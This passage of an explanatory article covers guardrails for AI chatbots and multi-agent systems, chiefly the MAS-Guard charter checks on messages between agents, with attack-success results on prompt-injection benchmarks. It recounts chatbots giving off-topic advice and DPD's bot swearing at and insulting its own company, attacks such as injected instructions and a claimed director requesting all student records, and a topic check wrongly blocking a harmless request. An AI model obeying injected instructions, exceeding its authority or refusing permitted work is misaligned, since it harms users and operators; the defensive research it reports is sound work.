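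Other assistants went off topic with much less persuasion. A reporter for The Information asked the website chatbot of Glean, which sells AI search, how much vodka to buy for a party of about 20. It recommended two to three bottles, then answered requests for medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt. A chatbot from AutoRabit, which helps developers manage code, advised first-time users of magic mushrooms to take a smaller dose. The answers alone don't show what safeguards either company had.

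The same is true of DPD's parcel chatbot. A working topic gate would have prevented its poem but wouldn't have helped the customer find his missing parcel. The chatbot also swore, told a joke and called DPD the "worst delivery firm in the world", and Time reported that the customer's post of the exchange had 1.3 million views.

### Charters for messages between agents

Some products divide the work among several agents, which are language models that can use tools and send one another messages. In an online shop, one agent might handle the chat with the customer, another look up orders and a third issue refunds. A gate on the customer's messages doesn't check the messages between agents, which could pass on a malicious instruction that one of them read in a document.

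Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, a system from Oracle, give each agent a written *charter*. The shop's refund agent might have this one:

| Part of the charter | What the shop writes |
|---|---|
| Job | Refund orders for the shop's customers |
| Message format it accepts | Plain text |
| Topics it must not be asked about | Code, general advice, lists of customers |
| Abilities it must not use | Running programs, browsing the web |

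The topic rules can form an allowlist, a blocklist, both or neither. When one agent writes to another, MAS-Guard checks the message against the sender's rules for output and the receiver's rules for input. Ordinary code checks the format, the declared capabilities and whether the two agents may communicate. A language model, Gemma 4 26B, judges the topic. Depending on the settings, a violation blocks the message, pauses it for the user's approval or sends the agent feedback so it can correct itself. If several checks disagree, the strictest decision applies. If the checks don't finish within a time limit (45 seconds in the experiments), the message goes through unchecked.

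MAS-Guard also has checks inside each agent that look for injected instructions in user messages and tool results, and for actions the user didn't ask for. Kachuee and colleagues tested the whole system on six collections of attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 27.1% to 4.8% with GPT-5.6 Terra as the agents' model, from 30.6% to 4.2% with Muse Glimmer 30B, and from 30.9% to 8.8% with Grok 4.3.

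They also switched components on and off, which shows how much the topic checks contributed. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra, leaving out one collection in which almost none did:

| Checks in use | ACIArena | AgentLeak | TAMAS | ASB | OverThink | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 23.1 | 7.6 | 44.6 | 34.5 | 27.1 |
| Topic only | 12.0 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 36.6 | 34.6 | 21.7 |
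| Local only | 23.8 | 10.2 | 5.9 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Local and topic | 12.0 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Everything | 11.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 4.8 |

Topic checks helped most in the first three collections, where several agents work together and attacks travel in their messages. They did little on ASB, where a single agent faces malicious tools and injected instructions. The overall figure understates their effect because OverThink, which supplied 2,324 of the 6,615 attacks, had no topic rules in its charter. Excluding OverThink, topic checks alone reduced successful attacks from about 23% to 15%.

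The charters were based on unusually good information. A language model wrote them from each benchmark's documentation and sample cases, and many of the forbidden "topics" describe misconduct, such as tampering with answers or claiming false authority. For AgentLeak, the researchers built a charter for each case from its list of permitted and forbidden data. An organization that writes its charters before anyone has attacked its system would probably get weaker protection.

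The effect on legitimate work is harder to see. Kachuee and colleagues measured how well the agents completed harmless tasks, and with GPT-5.6 Terra the score fell from 50.0% to 48.4%. Their criterion allowed any score above the lower end of the unguarded system's confidence interval, about 47.9%. The drop doesn't show how often the system wrongly refused harmless requests, because an agent can recover from a blocked message or fail a task for other reasons. In one harmless AgentLeak case, the topic check blocked a request for a document for collecting too much data, although the document contained only permitted data.

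### On topic but unauthorised

In one TAMAS test, an agent had to prepare a quiz for one student. An attacker who claimed to be an e-learning director asked for the individual records of every student. The local checks let the request through, and so did the checks on format and capabilities, since the agent could fetch such records. The topic check blocked it as an expansion of the agent's authority.

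That worked because the request visibly went beyond the task. Suppose instead that the shop's refund agent receives "Refund £80 for order 4417 to the card ending 2210." Handling such requests is the agent's job. A classifier that reads only the message can't determine whether the order belongs to this customer, whether it cost £80 or whether the shop has already refunded it, because those facts are in the shop's database. Adding "the manager has approved this" might even make the message look more legitimate.

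MAS-Guard's local check on actions can't be relied on to stop a dishonest refund claim either, because it tests whether an action fits what the user wanted, and a dishonest customer does want the refund. Kachuee and colleagues exclude business rules and the authorisation of destinations from that check, and treat access control and tool permissions as separate protections that MAS-Guard can't replace. Uber's gate has a similar gap, since the version Pal and colleagues evaluated checks the user's message and the final reply but not the actions in between. The shop would need to build the rule into the refund tool, so that it looks up order 4417 and pays only if the customer, the amount and the card all match.
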